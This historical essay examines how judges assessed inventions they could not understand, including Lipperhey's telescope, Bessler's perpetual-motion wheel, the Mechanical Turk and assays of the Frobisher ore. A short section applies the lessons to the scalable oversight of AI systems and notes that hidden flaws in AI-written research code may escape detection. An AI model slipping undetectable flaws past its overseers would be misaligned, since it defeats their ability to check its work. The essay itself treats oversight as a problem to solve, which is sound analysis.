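# How rulers, courts and publics judged inventions they could not understand

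## The problem of judging a claim one cannot follow

Checking without comprehension means testing whether a claim is true without being able to follow why it is true. From the fifteenth century onwards, rulers, law courts, learned societies and investors in Europe often did this when people offered to make gold, find a ship's longitude, deliver obstructed births or build wheels that would turn for ever. Here, the claimant is the person making such an offer, and the judge is whoever must decide whether to believe it, in or out of a courtroom. The judge usually knew less about the matter than the claimant, who usually stood to gain from being believed.

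In late September 1608 a spectacle maker from Middelburg named Hans Lipperhey came to The Hague with a letter of recommendation and a tube holding two lenses. The town was full of diplomats negotiating a truce between the Dutch Republic and Spain. Count Maurits of Nassau, who commanded the Dutch army, had the tube tried on the tower of his quarters and showed it to Ambrogio Spinola, the Spanish commander. According to a newsletter from that October, printed in *The origins of the telescope* (Van Helden, Dupré and colleagues, 2010), people could see the clock at Delft, about 10 kilometres away, and the church windows of Leiden, about 23 kilometres away. Spinola remarked that he would never be safe again, since the Dutch could now see him from afar.

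Nobody on the tower where Lipperhey's telescope was tested in 1608 could have properly explained why it worked. Johannes Kepler published the first theory of the telescope in 1611, and mathematicians of the previous century had wrongly expected such a device to need very large mirrors or lenses. Rolf Willach argues that the solution was to cover most of the front lens and leave a small opening. *The invention of the telescope* puts the reduction at roughly 3 centimetres to 1. A judge who relied on the best theory available might well have rejected the device. The States General, the Republic's governing assembly, instead resolved that each province should send a delegate up the tower to look through it. Lipperhey had asked for 1,000 guilders per instrument, but the next day the assembly agreed to buy three for 900 in all, with 300 paid in advance.

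### Claimants and judges

Alchemists found places at princely courts by promising to turn base metal into gold. Instrument makers like Lipperhey brought a device and hoped for a privilege or a payment. "Projectors", as the English called them, sold schemes, often before they had built anything. *Spin Doctors*, an interview (Turner and Schaffer, 2013), discusses the London market around 1720, when joint-stock companies were rumoured to be ready to invest hundreds of thousands of pounds in perpetual-motion wheels. Johann Bessler, a Saxon clockmaker who went by the name Orffyreus, was reportedly asking £20,000 for the secret of his wheel. Isaac Newton's unmatched knowledge of mechanics did not make him a good judge of a venture. He was then president of the Royal Society, and he seems to have had about the same sum in the South Sea Company when its shares collapsed.

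The judges had varied backgrounds. Maurits had studied mathematics under Simon Stevin, one of the leading mathematicians of the day, and was fond of gadgets. The Venetian Senate gave a foreigner's spyglass to the scholar Paolo Sarpi to test. A Leiden physics professor and a Viennese courtier with an architect's training inspected Bessler's wheel in 1721. The historian Simon Schaffer says of the pair that it was not at all obvious whom to trust about what machines could do. Official favour did not always mean that anyone had shown the invention to work. Rienk Vermij, in the volume edited by van Helden and colleagues, notes that Dutch patent applicants often did not have to prove that their inventions worked. He reads Lipperhey's patent request mainly as a legal framework for a reward that Maurits wanted the States to pay.

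### Why honest claimants kept secrets

Most claimants would not say how their inventions worked. This was poor evidence of fraud, because ideas had so little legal protection that honest inventors also had reason to keep them secret. Within a fortnight of Lipperhey's demonstration, two other men had claimed to know the same art. Officials worried that nobody could keep the secret "after the shape of the tube has been seen". The States refused the patent in December. By then the French ambassador had found an engineer in Maurits's army who could copy the device, and by the following spring spyglasses were on sale in Paris. The buyers wanted secrecy as well. The newsletter, which also appears in the University of Oxford's *The telescope*, reports that Lipperhey would receive more money if he told nobody how to make one.

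Craftsmen had struggled for centuries to keep their methods secret. *Commentary on the Venetian Statute of 1474* (Kostylo, 2008) describes how, by 1271, the glassmakers' guild in Venice threatened to fine members who took the craft elsewhere, and how Genoa in 1529 offered up to 200 ducats to anyone who killed a fugitive artisan. The risk of theft was real. Angelo Barovier, the Venetian inventor of crystal glass, entrusted his colour recipes to his daughter. When she left them out one day, a glassmaker named Giorgio Ballarin copied them and passed them to a rival. Ballarin later became one of the leading glassmakers of Murano.

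Secrecy counts against an inventor only to the extent that frauds are more secretive than honest people, so a judge could learn almost nothing from it in a trade where everyone kept secrets. Filippo Brunelleschi, who built the dome of Florence cathedral, refused to disclose his construction methods to the guildsmen. He also hid his design for a new kind of cargo boat, and in 1421 the city gave him a three-year monopoly to persuade him to reveal it. The text of the grant, which dollyoko's *The First Patents* gives in translation, records that he did not want anyone else to reap the fruit of his work without his consent. He was equally secretive about both projects, yet the dome still stands and the boat sank or lost its cargo partway up the Arno.

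### "How does it work?" and "does it work?"

A judge who could not get an explanation of an invention, or could not have followed one, could still ask whether it worked. Sarpi argued for this approach in a letter written after he first heard reports of the Dutch spyglass. Philosophers, he said, teach that one should not speculate about a cause before seeing the effect with one's own eyes, so he would wait for the spyglass to reach him. The spyglass was well suited to this kind of test, because anyone who doubted what it showed of the Delft clock could go to Delft, an hour and a half away by road, and check.

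Thomas Newcomen's steam engines, which British mines were using by the 1710s, could be judged in the same way. They combined cylinder-making from the gun trade, boilers from distilling and gearing from clockmaking. Schaffer says that very few people understood them, and foreign observers found them thoroughly mysterious. A mine owner could still judge an engine by whether the water in his shaft was going down.

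Watching Bessler's wheel turn could not settle his claim about it, although the case looks similar. The visitors of 1721 saw the wheel turning, felt it nearly lift them off the ground when they tried to stop it, and found no connection between it and the rest of the room. But Bessler claimed that it turned with no outside source of power and would do so indefinitely, which is partly a claim about how it worked. Before relying on whether an invention works, a judge has to ask whether the claim is also about how it works.

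### When quality shows

Economists have terms for a related problem. In 1970 Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when a buyer can discover their quality. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, illustrate his classes with clothes, which a buyer can inspect in the shop (a search good), and wine, which a buyer can judge only by drinking it (an experience good). Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even afterwards. Car repair is the usual example, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed a new engine or a turn of a screw.

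Lipperhey's telescope was close to a search good. A steam engine was an experience good. Schaffer says that even genuine engines regularly broke down or blew up, so a buyer learned an engine's worth over months of pumping and depended heavily on whoever repaired it. Much of medicine was, and still is, a credence good, because a patient who recovers cannot tell whether the remedy helped.

Credence goods are hard to police because a partial check tends to replace one kind of cheating with another. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, give the example of a car repair. If the customer pays only when the car runs, a dishonest mechanic does the cheap repair and bills for the expensive one. If the customer also asks to see the replaced part, the mechanic can no longer bill for work he did not do, but he can do unnecessary work. Dulleck and Kerschbamer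 also cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family.

Whether competition solves this problem depends on the assumptions. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, sellers deal honestly if customers are alike, if it pays to have one expert both diagnose and treat, and if customers can either verify the treatment or hold the seller liable for a bad result. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) model customers who differ in ways sellers cannot see and who cannot assess the service before or after buying it, and prove that such a market has no equilibrium free of fraud. Projectors' customers look more like those in Chiu and Karni's model.

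### Two errors and a base rate

A judge can err by believing or paying for an untrue claim (false acceptance) or by turning away a true one (false rejection).

Wrongly rejected inventions are hard to study because most disappear with the claimant, without the angry creditors and records that wrongly accepted ones leave behind. This makes the Chamberlen family a valuable case. They were London practitioners of midwifery who had invented the obstetric forceps and kept them secret. According to the University of Houston's series The Engines of Our Ingenuity, they carried the instrument into birthing rooms in an ornate box. In 1670 Hugh Chamberlen went to Paris to sell the secret to the French government. François Mauriceau, the most famous obstetrician in France, tested him by asking him to deliver a thirty-eight-year-old woman whose pelvis, Hektoen International (2025) reports, was severely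 deformed. Chamberlen failed, and mother and child both died. Phillips, in *Men-Midwives of the past*, says the attempt ruptured her uterus and that Chamberlen quickly left France without a sale.

Yet the forceps worked, and doctors still use them in difficult births. Mauriceau had set only one trial, on about the hardest case he could have found, and a useful instrument could easily fail it. The Chamberlens also sought a patent in England in the 1680s and did not get it. Gooch, in *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery*, describes a petition, found behind a trap-door in the family's old house in Essex, that offered to disclose the secret if the House of Commons would pay. Phillips blames the Chamberlens, with some reason, for holding back knowledge that women badly needed, but the judges' refusals also harmed women in labour.

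It can be right to turn down an invention even when the claims made for it are true. The foreigner who brought a spyglass to Venice in the summer of 1609 had an instrument that worked as he said, probably magnifying about four times, but it was not worth his asking price. Sarpi thought it useless for war, and the Senate did not buy it. In August Galileo showed the senators one that magnified eight or nine times, and they gave him tenure and doubled his salary.

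How much a judge should believe a claimant who passes a test depends on the base rate, the share of all claims of that kind that are true. Suppose that one claimant in 50 is genuine and that genuine claimants pass 95% of the time. Of 1,000 claimants, 20 are genuine and the other 980 are frauds, including those who have deceived themselves. The Public Domain Review's *The Dreams of an Inventor in 1420* describes a period when people knew so little about mechanical force that almost any design could look practical to its inventor.

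| | Frauds pass half the time | Frauds pass 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine claimants who pass | 19 | 19 |
| Frauds who pass | 490 | about 10 |
| Chance that a claimant who passes is genuine | 3.7% | 66% |

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *p* the rate at which genuine claimants pass and *q* the rate at which frauds pass, the chance that a claimant who passes is genuine is *bp* / (*bp* + (1 − *b*)*q*). Here the result depends almost entirely on *q*. If every genuine claimant passed the first test, the 3.7% would rise only to 3.9%. For a claimant who passes to be more likely genuine than not, frauds must pass less than about 1.9% of the time. An impressive demonstration that a competent trickster can also perform is therefore very weak evidence, however reliably it works for honest claimants. Mauriceau's test had the opposite fault. Few frauds would have passed it, but its *p*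 was so low that a failure gave almost no evidence about the forceps.

A low enough base rate can make testing pointless. By 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences had stopped considering perpetual motion schemes, and Schaffer stresses that it did so decades before physics could prove them impossible. The decision makes sense if the Academy assumed that sound schemes were very rare. If only one in 10,000 were sound, a claimant who passed even the strict test in the table would have less than a 1% chance of being genuine. A blanket refusal would also have turned away any genuine claim, though for perpetual motion there were none.

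### Scalable oversight

AI safety researchers call their version of this problem scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work the supervisors cannot fully evaluate unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes a 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues, which concerns systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Here the claimant is the AI system or the company offering it. The historical cases are useful because we now know which claimants were telling the truth, and so can see which checks would have caught the others.

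Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving such work without understanding it is meaningless. That claim is too broad, since the delegates on the tower approved something none of them understood and got three good telescopes. But the delegates were buying a search good, whose quality a buyer can check before buying. A flaw in AI-written research code can pass into the next model a laboratory trains, and Bodkin and colleagues warn that it may then be hard to fix and perhaps impossible to detect. In that case the laboratory is in the same position as the car owner.

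## Demonstrations arranged by the inventor

People who came to see Johann Bessler's wheels had much less freedom than the delegates who tried Lipperhey's telescope, who could point it at whatever they liked. Bessler decided where each wheel stood and kept its mechanism covered. Visitors could push the wheel, stop it and listen to it, but not look inside. Under these conditions, he won over Gottfried Leibniz and a ruling prince.

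### The early wheels

Bessler came from a peasant family near Zittau in Saxony. Jenkins (2013), in *The mechanical career of Councillor Orffyreus, confidence man*, describes how he deserted from the army and worked for a time as a healer and a watchmaker. In an Italian monastery he saw a roasting spit that turned by itself, and he became obsessed with perpetual motion. From 1712 he exhibited wheels that he said ran on falling weights alone. Gould (1928), in *The Wheel of Orffyreus*, collected the figures reported for these wheels.

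| Place and date | Diameter | Thickness | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gera, 1712 | 3 feet | 4 inches | Lifted several pounds |
| Draschwitz, 1713 | 5 feet | 6 inches | 50 turns a minute; lifted 40 lb |
| Merseburg, by 1715 | 6 feet | 1 foot | Lifted 70 lb |
| Weissenstein, 1717 | 12 feet | 14 to 18 inches | 26 turns a minute; drove a water screw |

The lifting was less impressive than it looks. Each of the first three wheels wound up a rope for only a minute or so, and Gould thought the momentum of the spinning wheel did much of the lifting. A committee examined the Merseburg wheel in October 1715 and certified it as a true perpetual motion, but this did not quiet the critics. One pamphleteer offered Bessler 1,000 thalers to show that it could run for a month, or lift 70 lb, as he had claimed.

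Leibniz visited Bessler at Draschwitz in 1714. Two years later he told the Tsar's physician that the wheel was a valuable invention and that he had advised testing it for several weeks under strict guard. He said the resulting testimonial would encourage some prince to pay well for the secret. His support was odd, because he had long argued that gravity alone could never keep a machine going, and Jenkins suspects that he was looking for a new patron. His advice was sound in one respect, since a wound spring would run down in that time. But he was helping Bessler impress a buyer, who would have had other concerns as well.

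### The sealed room

Bessler's patron was Karl, Landgrave of Hesse-Kassel, who collected clocks and steam engines. Karl made him a commercial councillor and gave him rooms in Weissenstein castle. Bessler built a 12-foot wheel there and covered it in waxed linen, and only he and Karl ever saw the mechanism inside.

On 31 October 1717 Bessler was asked to move the wheel to another room of the castle, where people could walk all round it. On 12 November Karl and some of his officials watched it running there, then closed and sealed the doors and windows. They broke the seals on 26 November, found the wheel turning and sealed the room again. On 4 January 1718 the seals were intact and the wheel was still turning. In a certificate dated the following May, Karl declared that the precautions left no room for suspicion of fraud.

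The seals did keep people from coming in by the door to push the wheel or wind it up. The length of the trial also makes a hidden spring or clock weight very unlikely. At 26 turns a minute, the wheel would have turned almost two million times between the first sealing and the last opening. If it weighed two hundredweight, which Gould thought far too low, and friction at its three-quarter-inch pivots was a tenth of the load, overcoming that friction would have taken as much energy as a one-tonne weight gives up in falling about 1.2 kilometres. But the drum was only 12 feet across. A feeble clockwork also couldn't have rested between inspections and started when needed, because it would have had only seconds to bring the wheel to full speed.

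The sealed room did not rule out a drive that came up through the posts holding the wheel. Gould describes how a gut line might have run from the next room up the inside of a post and turned a small roller on which the wheel's axle rested. In Bessler's own engraving, one of the posts has a hole with a rope passing through it, which weakens the post and serves no mechanical purpose that Gould could find. Moving the wheel away from the walls did not rule out a line through the floor. Bessler also had up to twelve days to set up before anyone sealed the room. Nobody saw the wheel between inspections, so an accomplice would have had to turn it only when Karl's party was due.

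In 1813 a showman named Redhoeffer used a hidden drive to run a machine in New York. The engineer Robert Fulton had some onlookers break a few thin struts that joined the machine to the wall. They found a catgut line running under the floorboards to a distant loft, where an old man sat turning a crank.

Gould did not believe that Bessler had done the same, because hiding such a mechanism in someone else's castle would have been difficult and very risky. He also had the evidence of a professor who had looked at the bearings.

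### The professor and the bearings

By the summer of 1721 the wheel was for sale. That August, according to Schaffer's *The show that never ends* (1995), Isaac Newton and the Royal Society's projectors received reports of it from the Leiden professor Willem 's Gravesande and the Viennese courtier Joseph Emanuel Fischer von Erlach, who had inspected it at Weissenstein.

When 's Gravesande turned the wheel gently, it stopped as soon as he took his hand away. When he gave it a good push, it sped up by itself, reaching 25 or 26 revolutions a minute within two or three turns. Fischer spent two hours on similar trials and heard about eight weights fall softly on the descending side at every turn. He told John Desaguliers, the Royal Society's curator of experiments, that this gain in speed convinced him more than watching the wheel run for a year would have, because a coasting wheel could only slow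 down. This was a good argument against coasting, but it did not show where the power came from, since a person cranking in the next room would have produced the same effect.

Karl told both men that the mechanism was very simple. According to Fischer, he said that a carpenter's boy could build the machine after seeing the inside. Gould took this as strong evidence against fraud, since Karl had nothing to gain from one. But if the drive ran through a post, Karl would have seen only a wooden frame and some weights inside the drum, and he may have described them honestly without knowing about the drive.

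's Gravesande also already had a theory that made such a wheel possible. A body that falls from a height *h* reaches a speed of √(2*gh*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, so a fall of 4 feet makes it only twice as fast as a fall of 1 foot. René Descartes had held that nature conserves mass times speed. If so, a weight that dropped 1 foot four times would yield four units of this quantity, while raising it 4 feet again would take only two, leaving a surplus of two on every round. 's Gravesande later dropped weights into soft clay and found that the dents grew in proportion to the height of the fall, and therefore to the square of the speed. By this measure there was no surplus, and in 1722 he withdrew the argument, but he still believed in the wheel. The mathematician Johann Bernoulli had suggested to him that it might combine gravity with some other "active principle", and 's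 Gravesande held to this for the rest of his life, although Bessler had always said that weights alone drove it.

Karl had the bearings uncovered at 's Gravesande's request. 's Gravesande examined the brass plates under the axle and found no trace of a connection with the adjoining room. The next day Bessler smashed the wheel and wrote on the wall that the professor's impertinent curiosity was the cause. Gould points out that 's Gravesande's report, which Bessler had feared, was favourable.

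Bessler's rage is hard to explain as an honest inventor's fear that someone was stealing his secret. The secret was supposed to be the arrangement of weights inside the drum, and a genuine inventor had little to lose from 's Gravesande looking at the supports. 's Gravesande thought Bessler mad, and does not seem to have considered that the bearings might have been worth protecting.

### The evidence against the wheel

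In 1716 the mining engineer Johann Gottfried Borlach published an engraving of how he thought the Merseburg wheel worked. It shows a man on the far side of a wall pulling a rope to rock a beam, which turns a crank on the wheel's axle. Gould thought that such an arrangement would not have deceived a child. Bessler reprinted the picture to ridicule it, but Jenkins found that he had first added handles to the axle and obscured the crank. The engraving was a crude guess at the mechanism, but it gave a buyer reason to search the next room.

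Andreas Gärtner, a model maker in Dresden, also called the wheel a trick. According to Turner and Schaffer, he then made a very good living by showing the trick himself. Christian Wagner, a Leipzig mathematician, said that he too could exhibit a machine that used hidden machinery to do everything reported of the Merseburg wheel. A copy like Gärtner's shows that a trickster could pass the same demonstration, although the copy does not prove that the original was a fraud. Bessler's success in the demonstration was therefore very weak evidence for his wheel.

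In 1727 Bessler's maid, Anne Rosine Mauersbergerin, ran away and said that she, Bessler, his wife or his brother Gottfried had always turned the wheels from an adjoining room. She produced a written oath of secrecy that Bessler had forced her to sign. It also emerged that Bessler's wife had reported the deception to a government official some time before, and that the official had angrily told her to keep quiet.

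's Gravesande dismissed the maid's testimony because the notes he had made the day after his examination left no room for a drive from outside. If she said such a thing, he wrote, she was telling "a great falsehood", and he paid "little attention to what a servant can say about machines". Her mechanical details were vague, although they fitted Borlach's charge that one of the posts was hollow. But the important part of her testimony was that she had sat in a room and turned a crank, and she was in a better position than any professor to know that. His own evidence was weaker than he supposed. Jenkins argues that an axle turning freely in open bearings does not rule out a mechanism inside the post. Gould, who trusted 's Gravesande, once saw a competent watch repairer dismantle, clean and reassemble a small fake perpetual-motion wheel without finding the clockwork that drove it.

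Jean Allamand, who edited 's Gravesande's works, suggested that Bessler had the maid turn a dummy crank to mislead spies. This is possible, but it does not explain why Bessler's wife would have reported him too. Her report is substantial evidence because she lived on the income from the wheel. The official who silenced her served a ruler who had publicly certified the wheel.

Schaffer is more cautious than Jenkins about the standard story. He calls himself "pretty open-minded" and finds it a little implausible that an old lady next door turned the wheel. He guesses that it was connected through its supports to some kind of pump with an outside source of power. He agrees that the weights in Bessler's diagrams make no sense and that a wheel of that size would have had enormous friction. His account therefore leaves open who or what drove the wheel, but gives little reason to doubt that the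 power came from outside it.

There was also an argument from mechanics. On 9 November 1721 the Royal Society heard a paper by Desaguliers, *Remarks on some attempts made towards a perpetual motion*. It addressed the "overbalanced" wheel, whose weights hang further from the centre on their way down than on their way up. This seems to give the descending side a permanent advantage. Desaguliers replied that only the height through which a weight rises or falls matters, not the length of its path. In a full turn every weight rises as far as it falls, so nothing is left over to overcome friction.

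This refuted Bessler's own account of his wheel more than fifty years before the Paris Academy stopped examining such schemes. It could not rule out the unknown principle that Bernoulli and 's Gravesande fell back on. Since 's Gravesande was himself a leading teacher of Newton's physics, the refutation was also of limited use to a prince or an investor who could not follow it and who did better to rely on what the maid said.

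The authorities questioned and arrested Bessler in 1733, three years after Karl's death, but he was free again by 1738. He died in 1745 in a fall from a windmill he was building.

### The chess-playing Turk

In 1770 Wolfgang von Kempelen, a Hungarian official at the court of Maria Theresa, presented a figure in Turkish dress that sat behind a wooden chest and played chess, usually winning. Unlike Bessler, who hid the works of his wheel, Kempelen opened his machine up, and he misled people just as well. Johann Maelzel later took the machine on tour. *The Last of a Veteran Chess Player*, by Mitchell, whose father was the machine's last owner, gives the fullest description of its insides.

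Before each game the exhibitor unlocked the doors of the chest, pulled out its drawer and held a candle behind the machinery. *Observations on the Automaton Chess Player*, a pamphlet of 1819, explains that the candle was meant to banish all suspicion of a hidden person. The exhibitor then closed the chest and wound the machine with a key. According to American Heritage, Maelzel seated the opponent twelve feet away behind a silk cord at his shows and carried the moves between two boards.

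Few people seem to have believed that the clockwork was thinking. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Debunking the Mechanical Turk Helped Set Edgar Allan Poe on the Path*, most thought that a human controlled the machine and wondered how. Kempelen himself called it an illusion. The open doors misled doubters into looking for wires and magnets that the exhibitor might be working from across the room.

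Joseph Racknitz was one exception. According to Skeptoid, he worked out that a very small person could lie flat inside the chess-playing Turk while its doors were open, then sit up to play. By his measurements, the player had to be under five feet tall and less than seven inches thick when lying down, which made the idea easy to laugh at.

Robert Willis did better in 1821. In *An Attempt to Analyse the Automaton Chess Player, of Mr. de Kempelen*, he noted that the Turk's exhibitor, Maelzel, always opened the doors in the same order and showed the machinery only when it was still. An inventor with real clockwork would have wanted people to see it run. Clockwork also needs winding in proportion to the work it does, but the Turk once played sixty-three moves on a single winding. At other times Maelzel wound it again after seven moves or three, and once after none. The key seemed to make the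 same number of turns however many moves had been played, so it could not have been driving anything.

Willis then measured the chest. The drawer stopped short of the back and left a space 14 inches deep, 8 inches high and nearly 4 feet long that the audience never saw. He showed, door by door, how a player of ordinary size could move around inside and stay hidden. Most spectators left thinking they had seen the whole chest open at once, although nearly half of it had been out of sight.

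The argument from winding is the best of these, because it required no understanding of how a chess machine might work. Willis's claim that no mechanism could ever respond to the changing circumstances of a game was weaker, and computers now play chess far better than people do. Edgar Allan Poe made a similar mistake in his 1836 essay when he argued that a "pure machine" would always win, since computers still lose to one another. Library of America (2018) notes that Poe was right about the hoax but wrong in many of his speculations.

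Poe's best evidence concerned Maelzel's attendant, Schlumberger. According to the summary in the New-York Spectator's *Notice of Maelzel's Chess-Player*, Schlumberger had no obvious duties and was always missing during a game, and the exhibitions stopped when he fell ill in Richmond. Two children in Baltimore had caught sight of him in May 1827, according to ChessBase's *Edgar Allan Poe vs The Turk*, but the Turk went on touring for years.

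Mitchell's account confirms that there was a player in the chest and a hidden space behind the drawer. The player sat on a sliding seat and worked the figure's arm with levers. Magnets in the opponent's chessmen moved small iron discs under the board, which showed him where the pieces were. Willis had wrongly supposed that the player looked out through the figure's waistcoat and put an arm into its sleeve.

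In Mitchell's story, Napoleon lost to the Turk and then tried some experiments. Before the second game he put a large magnet on the board, but Maelzel smiled and moved it away. Before the third he wrapped the figure's head and body in a shawl, and the Turk won again. If the chest already worked as Mitchell describes, the shawl was useless because nobody was looking out through the figure, while the magnet Maelzel removed could have disturbed the discs and spoiled the game.

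A clockmaker in northern New York built a copy of the Turk that played just as well, with a player hidden inside. Maelzel bought it for 5,000 dollars and burned it, probably because it could have exposed how the Turk worked.

### Changing the conditions

In both cases the claimant chose the place, what stayed covered, and which questions people could ask. Bessler offered to open his wheel, but only after a buyer had deposited the full £20,000, which would be returned if the wheel proved false. Without that deposit, visitors could test almost everything about the wheel, but they could not check whether it was connected to something else.

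Karl had already made one useful change by having the wheel moved away from the wall. He could have gone further by having his own carpenters make new posts and setting the wheel up on them in a courtyard. That would have taken some timber and a few days' work, and it would have stopped a wheel driven from its old posts without affecting a genuine one. Since the linen cover could have stayed on, Bessler could not reasonably have objected that the move endangered his secret. Guards in the neighbouring rooms and an unannounced inspection would have taken even less effort.

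Maelzel's audiences could have tested his chess machine by asking him to open every door at once, or to let Schlumberger sit among them during a game. In London, a paper of snuff exposed a man hidden inside another self-moving wheel by making him sneeze. Philip Thicknesse, whom Gould quotes, reported in 1785 that the snuff proved the wheel "could not only move, but sneeze too, like a Christian".

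Tests like Napoleon's shawl work only if the judge guesses the trick. Moving the machine to a place the claimant has not prepared is a stronger test, because it defeats any trick that depends on the building, including ones the judge has never thought of. It would not have exposed the Turk, which ran on castors and carried its player inside.

A claimant can refuse to change a demonstration, and a judge who insists may lose a genuine invention. But refusing a change that would not harm an honest inventor is much better evidence of fraud than ordinary secrecy. By 1729 Jean-Pierre de Crousaz, a tutor at the Kassel court, was writing to 's Gravesande about another of Bessler's machines. It was much smaller than the old one and turned in only one direction. Bessler kept it at his house, and it could not be moved.

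## Testing the product: assays of gold and ore

Bessler's visitors could examine his wheel only where he had put it, but a prince who employed an alchemist could take some of the metal away and have somebody else test it. The usual test was the fire assay, which measures how much gold and silver a sample contains. According to the Canadian War Museum, assayers all over Europe used the same techniques by the sixteenth century, and illustrated manuals explained them.

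### How a fire assay works

The assayer ground up a sample of ore and weighed it. He heated a crucible until it glowed red and put in a little lead, then the ore, then more lead. Molten lead dissolves gold and silver and leaves most of the rock behind. After about an hour he took the crucible out and tapped it, so that the lead sank and the waste floated. Once it had cooled, he broke the crucible and kept the lump of lead.

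The next stage, cupellation, removed the lead. The assayer heated the lump with plenty of air in a cupel, a small cup of compressed bone ash. The lead oxidised and soaked into the cup, leaving a bead of gold and silver. He weighed the bead and hammered it flat. In the last step, called parting, he put it in nitric acid, which dissolves silver but not gold. He then weighed the remaining gold and subtracted that from the weight of the bead to find the weight of the silver. For a coin or an alchemist's ingot, he could skip the crucible and start with the cupel.

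An assay's result does not depend on where the gold came from, so a prince could use the test without any opinion on whether one metal can turn into another. Imitation gold made of base metals would disappear into the cupel or the acid. The assayers had little theory, since chemists of the time knew fewer than twenty elements, but they had constant practice on coin and plate. *A place of great trust to be supplied by men of skill* (Kilburn-Toppin, 2019) describes how juries of goldsmiths checked the Royal Mint's coins in a ceremony called the Trial of the Pyx.

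Assays still went wrong. A fourteenth-century note from the Mint recommended making at least three assays each time, because silver could spurt out of the cupel or a draught could cool it. Assayers could also be biased. In 1629 thirteen London goldsmiths accused the assayer at Goldsmiths' Hall, John Reynolds, of passing his friends' plate and having better work broken when he disliked the maker.

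### Gold that was there all along

An assay can show that an alchemist's product is gold, but not that he made it. In Chaucer's *Canon's Yeoman's Tale*, from the late fourteenth century, a swindler hides silver filings in a hollowed piece of charcoal and in a hollow stick, and seals both with wax. When the wax melts, the silver runs into the crucible. The victim takes the silver to a goldsmith, who tests it and correctly finds it genuine. In 1722 the chemist Étienne-François Geoffroy described many such tricks to the Paris Academy of Sciences, including crucibles with false bottoms that concealed gold.

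Princes hired alchemists under contract and sometimes executed those who failed. They could also take the simpler precaution of supplying the crucible, charcoal and stirring rod themselves. If they controlled everything that went into the pot, they could judge the result without understanding the process.

Assays of ore have the same weakness, because the assayer adds lead and other substances, and any gold or silver in them ends up in the bead. Scaling the result up to a ton multiplies the error. One grain of gold (about 65 milligrams) in a test of one pound of ore becomes more than four and a half ounces per ton, worth about £14 at 1578 prices.

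### The black stone

In 1576 Martin Frobisher sailed from London to look for a north-west passage to China. On an islet near Baffin Island one of his men picked up a black stone the size of a halfpenny loaf. Frobisher gave it to Michael Lok, a merchant and the voyage's main backer. In April 1577 Lok wrote an account for Elizabeth I of what he had done with the stone. Stefansson and McCaskill print this account in *The Three Voyages of Martin Frobisher* (1938).

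Lok first gave a small piece to Williams, the assay master at the Tower of London, without saying where it came from. Williams found only marcasite, a brassy iron mineral. A gold refiner called Wheeler said the same, and George Needham found no metal at all. In January 1577 Lok tried Giovanni Battista Agnello, a Venetian living in London, who showed him a very small amount of gold powder within three days. Agnello asked for another piece to make a better test and got more gold from it. Lok still did not believe him, so Agnello asked for a third piece. Lok gave him one but said he was amazed that Agnello had succeeded where three others had failed. Agnello replied that one must know how to flatter nature, and later that month he sent Lok a grain of gold.

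Francis Walsingham, the Queen's secretary, thought it "but an alchemist matter" of a kind that people had brought to the Queen before. He broke up a piece of the stone and gave it to several men. Some found nothing, but one man and the courtier Edward Dyer found a little silver. In March Walsingham had Lok take another piece to a Frenchman named Geoffrey and say that it came from Ireland. Geoffrey also found only a little silver.

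Agnello, meanwhile, offered to buy the ore, first at £20 a ton and then at £30, which suggests that he believed his own result. But under the contract Lok would pay to dig and ship it, and Agnello would pay in quarterly instalments after it reached London. Walsingham objected that Agnello was poor. Sir John Berkeley signed as his guarantor, then joined some friends in having their own workmen test the stone. At the end of March Sir William Winter, who was helping to organise the next voyage, showed Lok the gold they had found. Lok later watched the same workmen get results that came to £240 a ton.

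### From £240 a ton to nothing

The second voyage left in May 1577 to fetch ore. According to a company paper of 1579, summarised in Sainsbury's calendar of state papers, *East Indies*, the miners never found any more of the original stone. The paper is very hostile to Frobisher, but Lok and the others had every reason to wish this claim were untrue. The men instead loaded black rock from another island, 158 tons by later estimates. So even a perfect assay of the first stone could not have shown what the cargo contained.

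Back in England, the government drafted an order to keep ore in the Tower behind four locks, with keys for Frobisher, Lok and two officers of the Mint. This would protect the ore from thieves, but it did not control what the assayers added to it during testing.

The two main assayers were Jonas Schutz, a gold refiner from Saxony, and Burchard Kranich, a metallurgist whom Londoners called Dr Burcot. The yields they reported fell as the trials went on.

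| Date | Assayer and sample | Gold per ton | Value per ton, with silver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 1577 | Berkeley's workmen, first stone | over 80 oz | £240 |
| Autumn 1577 | John Brode and other London goldsmiths, second cargo | none | none reported |
| November 1577 | Kranich, black ore | 10 oz | not given |
| February 1578 | Kranich, one pound | 14 oz | £67 |
| February 1578 | Kranich, one hundredweight | 13.5 oz | £53 |
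| March 1578 | Schutz, two hundredweight | 2.6 oz | £23 15s. |
| January 1579 | Schutz, half a ton, third cargo | 1.2 oz | £10 |
| July 1583 | Williams, two trials of one hundredweight | none | almost nothing |

The March 1578 trial decided the matter. British History Online's *East Indies* gives the accompanying costs as £8 a ton to bring the ore home and £10 15s. to process it, which left a profit of £5. About two thirds of the supposed value was silver. The trial produced just over six ounces of silver, and if two of them had come from the lead instead of the rock, there would have been no profit. Three days later Walsingham wrote that the Queen was pleased to have a third voyage go ahead.

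Fifteen ships and more than 400 men sailed in 1578. According to Auger's *Martin Frobisher and the Baffin Fraud*, they brought back 1,136 tons of ore. Hogarth and Boreham's *Martin Frobisher's Northwest Venture, 1576-1581* reports that another ship, carrying about 110 tons, was wrecked in Ireland. The company's figure of 1,300 tons in store is higher, but it almost exactly matches the second and third cargoes combined.

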